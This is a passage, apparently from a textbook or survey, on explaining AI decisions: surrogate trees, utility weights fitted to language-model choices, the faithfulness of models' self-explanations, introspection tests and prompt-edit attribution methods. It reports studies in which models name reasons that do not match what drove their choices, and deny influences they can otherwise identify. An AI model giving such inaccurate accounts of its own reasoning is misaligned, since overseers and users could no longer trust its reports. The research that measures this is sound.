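Participants predicted significantly better with the path-based explanations than with no explanation, the samples or the plain listing. The appendix gives odds ratios of 14.2 against no explanation, 18.1 against the samples and 4.0 against the plain listing, but the main text matches these numbers to the comparisons differently. The safest reading is that the odds of a correct prediction were at least four times higher in each comparison. Someone who would otherwise be right half the time would then be right at least 80% of the time. The path-based explanations did not differ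 significantly from the expert's, but with only 16 informative pairs the study could easily have missed a difference.

Participants found the path-based explanations no more helpful than the sample-based ones, even though the sample-based ones had led to much worse predictions. In interviews, some said an explanation that didn't fit the agent's actual strategy could still be valid for another agent.

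Participants also did not reliably notice invented facts. They were not significantly more likely to mark an explanation as containing an error when it did contain one (odds ratio 1.6, p = 0.61). The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 10, so people may still notice some of these errors, but the result gives no support for relying on them to do so. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers should prevent invented facts at the source, and they found fewer of them when GPT-4 was given the path.

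The method does poorly when the agent is about to reach its goal. The path contains only the conditions behind the current action, which are little help in predicting what the agent will do once that action has cleared the rubble. For rescuing agents in this situation, GPT-4 predicted the next action correctly 40% of the time from its path-based explanation, compared with 75% using the samples and 65% with neither. Adding the full current state to the prompt might help, but the researchers didn't test this.

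Images are a more basic obstacle, because a decision tree needs inputs that mean something individually, such as "room contains rubble", and a condition on the brightness of one pixel would explain nothing. If the agent sees through a camera, another model would first have to convert the picture into named features, and its errors would carry over into the explanation. Even with suitable inputs, the tree may match the agent's decisions for different reasons, as the postcode tree did with the lender. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a match with the agent's actual decision process, and argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough for its purpose. That is reasonable for someone who works alongside a robot and needs to anticipate its next move, but not enough for an investigator who has to establish why the robot left a victim behind.

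## Reconstructing a utility function from a model's choices

A surrogate tree lists the conditions under which an agent acts, but not how much each condition matters relative to the others. If a model repeatedly chooses between options, an explainer can estimate relative importance by fitting a utility function to its choices. This gives each attribute a revealed weight, an estimate of its importance based on the model's choices rather than on any reasons it states. The explainer can then use these weights to decompose a choice much as if the model had exposed a utility function, although every part of the decomposition is an estimate.

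### From choices to weights

1. Choose the attributes and give each a few levels, such as low, medium and high.
2. Build pairs in which each option is better on something. If one option is better on everything, almost any weights predict the choice, so the answer reveals little about them.
3. Show every pair in both orders.
4. Repeat each question, because a language model samples its answers and may choose differently the next time.
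5. Fit a choice model to most of the pairs.
6. Test its predictions on the pairs held back from the fitting.
7. Split the predicted preference into one contribution per attribute.

The usual choice model is logistic. If $p$ is the probability that the model chooses option A over option B, then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f d_f.$$

Here $d_f$ is A's level on attribute $f$ minus B's, and $\beta_f$ is the attribute's revealed weight. The constant $\beta_0$ captures any general tendency to choose the option labelled A.

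Suppose a language model recommends flats, with low, medium and high ratings coded as −1, 0 and 1. A high price rating again means a low rent, and $\beta_0$ is zero.

| | Price | Space | Location | Condition | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed weight | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | |
| Flat A minus flat B | +1 | −1 | +1 | −2 | |
| Contribution | +1.2 | −0.8 | +0.5 | −0.6 | +0.3 |

The log-odds of 0.3 mean that the model recommends flat A with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.3})$, or 0.57. Price is the main reason for that recommendation, but it doesn't outweigh the disadvantages alone, which total 1.4, so a minimal sufficient explanation must also include location. Condition has the smallest weight but contributes more than location because the flats differ by two levels on it. In the other 43% of runs, the model recommends flat B, mainly because of space.

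The third step matters because a model can favour one label even when the options are identical. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) offered models two identical investment portfolios labelled A and B. An unbiased model would give each label half the probability. Llama 3.1 (8B) came fairly close, with an average split of about 58 to 42, but Qwen 3 (14B) gave one label more than 99.9%.

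Swapping the options removes a constant bias of this kind. If a model's log-odds for the label "A" are 2.3 when flat A has that label and 1.7 when flat B has it, the preference for flat A is half the difference, or 0.3. The remaining 2.0 is the bias towards the label. With only one order tested, the model would have seemed to strongly prefer whichever flat came first. Mazeika and colleagues think that models which always answer "A" for some pairs are expressing indifference in a format that doesn't allow it. In support of this, they found that averaging over both orders made fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out choices.

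### Revealed weights against stated reasons

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) used this procedure to test whether the attribute a language model names as most important is the one that best explains its choice. The decisions were about drugs, public policies and software, and every option had four attributes, each rated low, medium or high. For drugs, the attributes were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and the model had to pick the drug that would do the most for a patient over five years. It answered with a single line, such as "A. Safety.", naming its choice and the attribute it called most important.

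Each theme had 400 pairs for fitting and 100 for testing. Every pair appeared in four versions, which combined two orders of the attributes with two orders of the options, and the model answered each version three times. Freedman and Toni tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each in a reasoning and a non-reasoning setting. They fitted separate weights for each of the eight combinations of model and setting in each theme.

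| | Drugs | Policy | Software | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices predicted | 77.9% | 83.2% | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| Named attribute matches the revealed main reason | 57.4% | 69.7% | 55.9% | 61.0% |

Equal weights for all attributes would have predicted only 69.2% of the choices, so the fitted weights carry information. No weights could have predicted every choice, because the models sometimes answer differently when asked the same question again. For the two flats above, even the true weights would predict only 57% of the answers. Interactions between attributes seem to have mattered little, since a lookup table with its own probability for each combination of differences, smoothed towards an additive model, predicted 80.6%.

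The 61% average covers a wide range. The stated reason matched the revealed main reason for 37% of software choices by GPT-5-nano without reasoning, and for 85% of policy choices by GPT-5-mini with reasoning. Reasoning improved the match in all three themes for the two GPT models and Qwen, but worsened it in all three for Ministral, whose reasoning version is a separately trained model.

Near-ties account for part of the mismatch. The named attribute differed from the revealed one 42% of the time in the quarter of cases where the two largest contributions were closest together, compared with 11% where they were furthest apart. Random variation between runs explains less. When Freedman and Toni took the most common answer over all twelve runs of a problem, the choice matched the fitted model's prediction in 87% of problems, but the named attribute still matched the revealed one in only 57%.

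A mismatch could mean that the fitted weights, rather than the stated reason, are wrong. To test this, Freedman and Toni took three combinations of model and theme and removed one attribute at a time from the prompt. In the 314 test cases where the named and revealed attributes differed, removing the revealed attribute changed the choice 59% of the time, and removing the named one changed it 36% of the time. The results were similar when they kept the attribute but set it to medium for both options (60% and 31%). Some choices would have changed on a second run anyway, but that affects both figures. The revealed attribute seems to be the better guide when the two disagree, although in about two in five cases the choice stayed the same without it.

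The stated reasons were far from arbitrary. In two control versions of the drug theme, the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, either the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border, and the models named it in at most 0.3% of their answers. In a fresh session, the same models scored how decisive each attribute was. This more elaborate question did not improve the match, and the highest-scoring attribute was the revealed one 61.3% of the time. The mismatch also appeared in problems with six attributes instead of four. For hospital cybersecurity plans, the weights predicted 85% of GPT-5-mini's choices and 89% of Qwen3-14B's, but the named attribute matched the revealed one in 64% and 56% of cases.

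All of these decisions were artificial, with two options and neatly graded attributes. In that setting, the model's choices were quite predictable, but an explainer who relied on the model's own one-word reason would often have given the person the wrong main reason for a choice.

### One trade-off in twelve models

With only two attributes, the weights reduce to a rate of exchange between them. Buchanan and Foster measured how twelve models trade risk against return. Their portfolios had an expected return $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, both in percent, and they fitted the utility

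$$V = \mu - \beta R, \qquad R = \sigma^2 + \mu^2.$$

A positive $\beta$ means that the model avoids risk. The value was positive for all twelve models, ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 (8B).

That difference is large enough to reverse a recommendation. Suppose one portfolio has a return of 8% and a standard deviation of 15%, and a riskier one has 12% and 25%. The riskier portfolio returns 4 points more, but its $R$ is higher by 480. At Qwen's rate, the extra risk is equivalent to losing 1.5 points of return, so the riskier portfolio is better. At Ministral's rate, it is equivalent to losing 5.5 points, so the safer one is better. An investor could use this calculation to see why either model gave its advice and whether they would make the same trade.

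An explainer can rarely compare revealed weights with true ones, so Buchanan and Foster created a case where the intended weight was known. They trained one version of Llama 3.1 (8B) to choose with a $\beta$ of 0.0001 and another with 0.0045, then estimated $\beta$ from each version's preferences between other portfolios, obtaining 0.000087 and 0.00456. This is good evidence that the procedure works when a model follows a utility function of the assumed form.

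The untrained models followed a utility function less strictly. They always favoured a portfolio that was better on both return and risk, and their preferences rarely formed a cycle. But adding a third portfolio, worse than both of the others, changed the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. Buchanan and Foster score this on an index where 1 means no change. Llama 3.1 (8B) averaged 0.92, which means the odds changed by a factor of about 1.2, and Gemma 4 (31B) averaged 0.12, a factor of about 15. Weights fitted to choices between pairs may therefore misstate how strongly a model prefers an option from a longer list. The study covered only immediate one-token answers, and a model that reasons first might weigh risk differently.

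### Options without listed attributes

Some options have no obvious attributes to rate. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between outcomes such as receiving a kayak and a new species being discovered in the Amazon. For options like these, an explainer can fit a utility to each option as a whole. In the Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, the utility of option $x$ varies from one occasion to the next around a mean $\mu_x$ with variance $\sigma_x^2$. If the variation is normal and independent between options, then

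$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}.$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1.0 and 0.4 and both standard deviations are 0.5, $z$ is 0.85 and the model chooses $x$ about 80% of the time.

The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about repeatedly. Mazeika and colleagues started with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often, and fitted utilities to the choices. They then added pairs whose estimated mean utilities were close together and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons, refitted, and repeated these steps. For the same number of questions, the resulting utilities predicted choices better than utilities fitted to randomly picked pairs.

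The researchers' main finding was that, across 23 models, larger ones had more definite preferences, and the fitted utilities predicted more of their held-out choices. The rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them or changed the option labels. Some small models may have no stable utility function to recover, and the explainer can use the held-out accuracy to check whether a particular model does.

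One number per outcome still gives no reasons. It shows that the kayak ranks below the new species, but not what about the kayak put it there. To get named parts, the explainer has to use options that share a structure. Mazeika and colleagues did this with outcomes of the form "$N$ units of $X$" and fitted a curve for each kind of thing:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X.$$

Setting two such utility curves equal gives an exchange rate. For GPT-4o, about ten lives in the United States had the same utility as one life in Japan. The model might deny this preference if asked directly, so an explanation based on its statements could omit nationality.

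### Choices and other behaviour

A utility function can predict a model's choices accurately and still be irrelevant to everything else the model does. Zhou and Ackerman's fitted utilities predicted at least 88.9% of held-out choices for every combination of model and domain, but promising the models a high-ranked outcome didn't make them write any better.

Zhou and Ackerman also examined several innocent explanations for this gap between utility and behaviour. The quality of the work didn't improve as the difference in utility grew, and letting the models reason before writing an essay made no difference. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 people led to no better work than a competition with no stated prize. The stakes did affect the work when winning would fund something harmful, as judges then preferred it to work done with no stated outcome only 40.5% of the time. The study left out the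 most capable models of its time, so stronger models might behave differently.

Fitted utilities carry over to some other kinds of choice. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is consistent with Zhou and Ackerman's findings, because naming a painting is still a choice between outcomes and writing a good essay isn't. An explainer can use revealed weights for decisions like those in the fitting data, but needs separate evidence for any others.

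A model's answers about a general principle can differ from its choices in concrete scenarios. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) tested models on both. For example, they asked whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, then had the model choose "she" or "he" for a nurse and for an engineer. The probability of following a principle differed between the general question and the scenarios by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some of this may come from the questions themselves. One question was whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, which a model could answer correctly without sharing the preference. Still, differences this large are a reason to fit the weights on cases that closely resemble the decision being explained.

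### What choices cannot settle

More data won't resolve every doubt about the weights, because quite different utility functions can lead to exactly the same choices.

An explainer can infer a model's weights from its choices only relative to how random its answers are. Language models have a setting called temperature, which controls this randomness. Buchanan and Foster show that the coefficients fitted to sampled answers equal the model's weights divided by the temperature. Doubling both leaves every choice probability the same, so an explainer who doesn't know the temperature can't recover the absolute weights, but can recover their ratios. If the temperature in the example of the flats rose from 1 to 2, every contribution would halve and the probability of choosing flat A would fall from 0.57 to 0.54, but price would still count 1.5 times as much as space. That ratio is per level, so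 it also depends on how far apart the explainer set "low" and "high" for each attribute. If one model has larger coefficients than another, the reason may be only that its answers were less random.

Attributes that always change together present another problem. Suppose that in every pair the cheaper flat is one level better on price and one level worse on location. Weights of 1.2 and 0.5 then predict exactly the same choices as weights of 0.9 and 0.2, since only the difference of 0.7 affects the outcome. An explainer who can design the pairs can avoid this. Buchanan and Foster selected theirs to make the following quantity as large as possible, where the bars denote averages over pairs:

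$$\overline{(\Delta\mu)^2}\;\overline{(\Delta R)^2} - \left(\overline{\Delta\mu\,\Delta R}\right)^2.$$

It is zero when the differences in return and in $R$ are always proportional, and large when both vary widely and independently. Someone with only a log of past decisions has to accept whatever correlations the log contains.

An attribute missing from the list is harder to notice. If cheap flats also tend to have better photographs, and the model responds to the photographs, the fitted utility function will attribute their effect to price. Its predictions will remain good on held-out pairs from the same listings, where low prices and better photographs still occur together. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People assume that the reason was small classes or the liberal arts, not that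 Brown comes first in the alphabet. The choice fits both explanations equally well, so their assumption comes from what they know about students. Such background knowledge is less reliable for a machine-learning model, which may well respond to something like alphabetical order. The explainer can test an attribute by changing it alone, but only after suspecting that it matters.

The ambiguity is greatest for agents that act over many steps. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function under which an agent's observed behaviour would be optimal, and there are always many. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes all actions equally good. Less trivially, one can take any reward $R(s,a,s')$ for moving from state $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$, pick any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, and define

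$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

With discounting by $\gamma$, each $\Phi(s')$ cancels the next step's $-\Phi(s)$ over a whole course of action. If $\Phi$ is zero wherever an episode ends, only $-\Phi$ of the starting state remains. Every course of action from that state changes in value by the same amount, so the same ones remain best.

Rewards that imply different reasons can also fit the same behaviour. If a robot always takes the shortest route to its charging dock, where its run ends, the reward might be a bonus for reaching the dock or a penalty for every second until the run is over. Placing an off switch closer to the robot than the dock could distinguish these, because a robot given only the penalty would head for the switch. Without such a test, someone writing a rationale can report only that the robot acts as if it were rewarded for docking.

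### Scores whose parts have no names

A reward model's score for an answer is typically a weighted sum of thousands of features that a neural network has learned. The score therefore splits exactly into one contribution per feature, but the features have no names. Preference models that predict people's choices have the same form, so their features are unnamed too.

Wojtowicz and colleagues get the names of the dimensions from a language model, which reads pairs of options, such as two films, and lists reasons for choosing each. It condenses these reasons into 10 to 15 dimensions, such as "emotional depth" and "action intensity", and judges which option in many pairs has more of each. For each dimension, a regression finds the direction in the space of learned features that best matches those judgments. The new preference model scores an option using only a weighted sum of its positions along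 these named directions.

The named directions captured only 14% to 17% of the variation between moral dilemmas, films or wines, and 6% of the variation between language-model answers. For dilemmas and films, however, they predicted people's choices at least as well as the same number of unnamed directions selected to capture as much variation as possible. Most of the variation that the named directions missed was apparently of little use for predicting these choices.

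Two preregistered experiments tested the method on people. In one, 450 participants judged which of two actions in a moral dilemma was more ethical, and in the other, 449 chose films. Each participant made 20 choices, and the researchers used these to fit a model of that person's preferences. Named directions predicted held-out choices better than the same number of random directions did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

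Other participants saw three inferred preferences after each choice and could correct them. The table shows how much their corrections improved the predictions, in percentage points.

| Kind of correction | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Affirm or remove each inference | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Adjust each on a five-level scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Participants who affirmed or removed inferences about films clearly preferred the resulting summary of their tastes to one that ignored their corrections, even though it predicted their choices no better. They may have liked it because it repeated what they had told the system. A person's approval of such a summary is evidence that it is plausible, but not that the weights behind it are right. The experiments modelled people's preferences and didn't test whether the same method can name the parts of a machine's utility function, though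 that is a reasonable extension.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tried to separate what a whole population prefers from what each user prefers. Their reward for user $u$ is

$$r_u = e^{\top} V(\bar{w} + \delta_u),$$

where $e$ contains the learned features of an answer, the columns of $V$ are a few basic reward directions, $\bar{w}$ holds the weights that all users share, and $\delta_u$ is the user's personal deviation from them.

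The individual columns of $V$ have no fixed meaning, so we cannot name them and read their weights as reasons. With columns $v_1$ and $v_2$ and weights of 1 and 1, the reward direction is $v_1 + v_2$. Columns $v_1 + v_2$ and $v_2$ with weights of 1 and 0 give the same direction, and other users' weights can change to match, so that every prediction stays the same. Eldagla and colleagues therefore interpret only the combined directions, $V\bar{w}$ for the population and $V(\bar{w}+\delta_u)$ for a user.

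Even the combined direction was hard to name. The researchers compared it with directions for concepts such as confidence and fluency, which they derived from contrasting pairs of answers written by a language model. When two language models wrote pairs for six concepts from identical instructions, their directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.67, compared with about 0.95 between two halves of one model's pairs. For "repetition", the similarity was negative (−0.25). The population's preferences had similarities of only 0.03 to 0.08 with the concepts, so a label based on these similarities may depend on which model wrote the examples. Before using such a label in a rationale, an explainer should edit an answer to have more of the named quality and check that its score changes as expected.

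The personal part of the reward made no measurable difference. On Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences between language-model answers, removing every $\delta_u$ changed the accuracy on held-out choices by less than a tenth of a percentage point, even though the 200 users had typically made 225 comparisons each. On PRISM, a similar dataset with far fewer comparisons per user, a direction fitted to a user's own choices predicted them no better than one fitted to another user's.

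The method can find individual preferences when they are strong enough. After the researchers planted opposite preferences in two groups of PRISM users, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. Weaker preferences, or ones that the learned features don't capture, may still exist in the original data. But the model fitted to that data supports only claims about what users in general prefer, so it gives no basis for telling a particular user that an answer scored highly "because you value brevity".

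## Asking a language model for its own reasons

Estimating weights from choices takes hundreds of queries, but a language model will give reasons for a decision when asked. These self-explanations differ from the other evidence because they come from the system that made the decision. The model may have information about its own processing that no outside observer has, which researchers call privileged access.

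However, its developers also trained the model to write coherent, helpful and agreeable text, and that training shapes its explanations too. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, describe self-explanations as highly plausible but questionably faithful, partly because models tend to agree with what their readers already believe. People have a similar weakness. In classic psychology experiments described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), participants confidently gave reasons that had demonstrably not caused their choices. Freedman and Toni's 61% match between named reasons and revealed weights suggests that a model's stated reasons carry information but aren't reliable enough to use unchecked.

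### Reports of weights that researchers chose

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested self-explanations in *Self-Interpretability* by training known weights into models, as Buchanan and Foster did to test revealed weights. They made up 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice. For example, "Macbeth" chose between condos and "Thor" between refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for condos, and each attribute got a random weight between −100 and 100. The decision-maker always chose the option with the higher weighted sum.

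The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, on 50 of these choices per decision-maker, or 5,000 in total. The examples never included the weights. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to the models' new choices to estimate the weights the models had learned. These correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In fresh conversations, the researchers also asked each model how heavily it would weigh each attribute when choosing for a given decision-maker, such as Macbeth. They asked ten times per decision-maker and averaged the answers.

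| Correlation between reported weights and weights used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, not trained on the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New kinds of choice, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New kinds of choice, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The first row is the control. The weights were random, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. Common sense therefore didn't help the original models, and their guesses were almost unrelated to the weights. The trained models couldn't have inferred the weights from their own answers either, because they never made choices and reported weights in the same conversation.

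For the third row, the models trained on correct reports for half of the decision-makers and were tested on the other half. The last two rows, which matter most for an explainer, cover decision-makers that appeared in no training data, so the models relied on their existing ideas about, for example, which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. Training on reports also made the models' reports about these decision-makers more accurate.

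A correlation of 0.5 means the reports account for only a quarter of the variation in the weights, and 0.75 means they account for a little over half, so any single reported weight can be far off. People do about as well as the trained models, with correlations of up to about 0.80 in the best study that Plunkett and colleagues cite.

They don't claim that the models introspected. Learning to make the choices may also have taught the models to describe them. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call this the most carefully controlled positive result in the field, but agree that the models may have retrieved a stored fact about themselves. A correct stored fact would still be useful in a rationale, but it would describe how the model generally weighs ceilings, which may not be what decided a particular answer. Singh and colleagues also point out that an outsider who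 can query the model can estimate the same weights from its choices.

### Whether the explanations help predict other decisions

For ordinary decisions, researchers can test simulatability, or how well someone can predict a model's other decisions after reading its explanation. If the explanation for a heart disease diagnosis is the patient's age, the reader should become better at predicting the model's answer for a similar but younger patient. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which a person or a language model makes the predictions.

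Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models answered yes-or-no questions from seven datasets, on topics such as heart disease, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas, and explained their answers. The researchers paired each question with another from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, giving 7,000 pairs. Most cases came from real records, which avoids the medically impossible patients that automatic editing can produce.

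Five predictor models then guessed each model's answer to the second question. They first saw only the original question and answer, and then saw the explanation too. Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the improvement in their accuracy as a share of the largest improvement possible:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

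If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 10 points out of a possible 30, so the NSG is 33%. A negative value means that the explanations misled the predictors.

Explanations from all 18 models raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 points. The NSG was 11.0% to 36.5%, so the best explanations removed about a third of the errors. Averaged over models, the NSG ranged from 6.0% for the moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes.

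Mayne and colleagues also sampled two models repeatedly to estimate how far random variation in the answers limits the NSG. Always predicting Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would give an NSG of 77.8%, compared with the 35.6% its explanations achieved. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Most of the shortfall is therefore due to something other than random variation.

An average gain can also hide bad individual explanations. In roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that its principle was not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men. A reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would let the car continue.

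### Self-knowledge or a good guess

An explanation might help predictors simply because it gives sensible reasons, whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | NSG, own explanations | NSG, outside explanations | Advantage in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
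| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations were better than the outside model's in every family, even when the outside model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access. But the outside explanations provided about 90% of the gain, so most of what a self-explanation conveys here seems to be a reasonable account, which another model could have written, of why a model would give that answer.

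Other tests have found no such advantage. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. They trained each model once on data about itself and once on data about the other. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other did after the same training. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites earlier work on judgments about language, where the advantage of self-reports came largely from similarity between models.

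Tests of whether models can report their internal states are also mostly discouraging. In some, researchers alter a model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it runs) and ask whether it notices. Singh and colleagues found that four open models often reported such tampering when the researchers had only written a manipulative prompt. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), eight open models' reports were no more accurate than guessing, although the tampering was clearly detectable in their activations. These results don't refute Mayne and colleagues, because noticing tampering is a different task from explaining a diagnosis, but they make it unwise to assume that a model's explanation comes from inspecting its own computation.

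### Objections to testing faithfulness this way

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that the usual faithfulness tests work for language models. Many of these tests delete the words an explanation cites and check whether the answer changes. But the answer may also change between runs, or because of a change as small as a missing comma. It may stay the same because the model falls back on general knowledge. Models sometimes still predict the sentiment of a review after every word expressing sentiment has been removed. Asking for an explanation can also change the decision.

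These are good objections to comparing one run before an edit with one run after it. They apply less to the study by Mayne and colleagues, who used naturally occurring cases and estimated the effect of random variation. Repeated runs and harmless control edits can address much of the remaining concern. Herrewijnen and colleagues also claim that models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs. That is hard to reconcile with the accurate reports that Plunkett and colleagues obtained, unless stored self-knowledge doesn't count as access.

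They propose judging self-explanations partly by whether the explanations help people act, for instance by giving a doctor arguments for and against a diagnosis. They don't mean this to replace faithfulness, because they consider it unsafe to act on an unfaithful explanation.

### Counterfactuals written by the model

A model can also write its own counterfactual explanation. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters. Each model had to classify a text, edit it as little as possible to change its own answer, and then classify the edited version. The texts were film reviews and pairs of sentences that might contradict each other.

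Larger models were much better at editing a text so that their own answer changed, and each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points to the success rate. This partly reflects general competence, since replacing "dull" with "gripping" in a review would probably change any good classifier's answer. When models had to identify the key evidence before editing it, their edits were smaller and overlapped more with the passages that people had marked as important. These counterfactuals were more plausible, but less faithful because they changed the model's answer less often.

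### Training models to disclose what influenced them

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for mentioning an influence exactly when it changed the model's answer. The researchers insert a word or a hint into a question and record whether the answer changes. For example, "Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report" becomes "Jordan secretly stayed late", and the model may switch from answering that Jordan wanted to help to answering that Jordan wanted the credit. Let $I$ be 1 if the insertion changed the answer and 0 otherwise, and let $M$ be 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion and 0 otherwise. The reward is 1 when $M = I$ and 0 otherwise.

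The researchers measured success by the correlation between $I$ and $M$ over a dataset in which half of the insertions had mattered. A model that always or never mentions the insertion scores zero. Two models with 8 billion parameters scored near zero before training. After training, they scored 0.54 and 0.40 when the insertions were random words, and 0.66 and 0.61 when they were hints such as a teacher's opinion about the answer.

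A simpler kind of training taught the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. They became good at this, but still tended to deny the influence when explaining their decisions. An explainer should therefore ask about a suspected influence directly, because a model that can identify an influence may still leave it out of a free-form explanation.

The improvement carried over to new datasets but hardly to new kinds of insertion. Training on random words gave one model a correlation of only 0.18 on hints, and training on hints didn't help with random words. Before training, the researchers determined which insertions mattered, but they didn't repeat this afterward, so some of the improvement may have come from the models' decisions shifting to fit the original labels.

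Results with planted hints can overstate how well training works in general. Karvonen and colleagues note that the method in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gained 35 percentage points with hints but only 2 on more general questions. When they trained models on open-ended explanations, the models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they confidently described specific effects that were often wrong.

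### Checking a reason by editing the prompt

Researchers can check a model's stated reason by changing the part of the prompt that supposedly mattered, running the model again, and measuring how often its behaviour changes. Karvonen and colleagues automated this with an AI agent that looks for unexpected behaviour, proposes possible causes, and tests each one using 30 responses to each version of the prompt.

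In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short program containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9, although the code returns values from 2 to 11. After the agent renamed the two parameters `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. The calculation was the same in both versions, so the names must have triggered the error.

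This edit worked well because it replaced the suspected cause and left everything else intact. Deletions can themselves affect the model, as LIME's grey patches can, so it is usually safer to substitute something neutral, such as another name of the same length or a medium value for an attribute.

The number of runs limits what the check can detect. If a behaviour occurs about half the time, two sets of 30 responses to the same prompt can easily differ by up to 25 percentage points by chance. Karvonen and colleagues therefore counted an edit as having an effect only if it changed the rate by at least 50 points, and as having no effect if it changed the rate by at most 15. Detecting changes half as large takes about four times as many runs.

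Researchers may still need these experiments even when they can see inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues gave a predictor three tools that translate a model's activations into words or named features, but none helped it predict the effect of an edit. The tools usually showed both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but almost never showed that one led to the other.

### Long prompts and words that work together

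Testing one edit at a time is slow for a prompt with hundreds of sentences, and it misses parts that matter only in combination. Attribution methods such as LIME instead hide many different sets of words or sentences. When the output is text, they usually record the probability the model assigns to its original answer while each set is hidden.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" to show why combinations of words matter. Suppose a model scores the sentence's sentiment as follows.

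| Words shown | Neither | "never" only | "fails" only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment score | 1 | −2 | −2 | 2 |

"Never" and "fails" each lower the score by 3 alone, but together they raise it by 1, so their interaction adds 7 points. Shapley values would give each word +0.5, and a reader would conclude that both are mildly positive, when the model is responding to a double negative.

Checking every combination is impractical for long prompts, since 100 sentences form about 75 million groups of five. SPEX relies on the observation that only a few combinations usually have much effect. It chooses which words to hide using patterns from error-correcting codes, which let a receiver recover a message from a noisy signal, and it recovers the list of influential combinations in a similar way. The method can handle about 1,000 inputs, but it takes around 20,000 queries for 100 inputs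 when it looks for groups of up to five.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, need about a tenth as many. They found that when a large group of words matters, smaller groups within it usually matter too. Decision trees are good at finding this kind of structure because they add one condition at a time. ProxySPEX therefore works in three steps:

1. Hide random subsets of the prompt and record the model's score for each.
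2. Train a surrogate made of many small decision trees to predict the score from which parts are visible.
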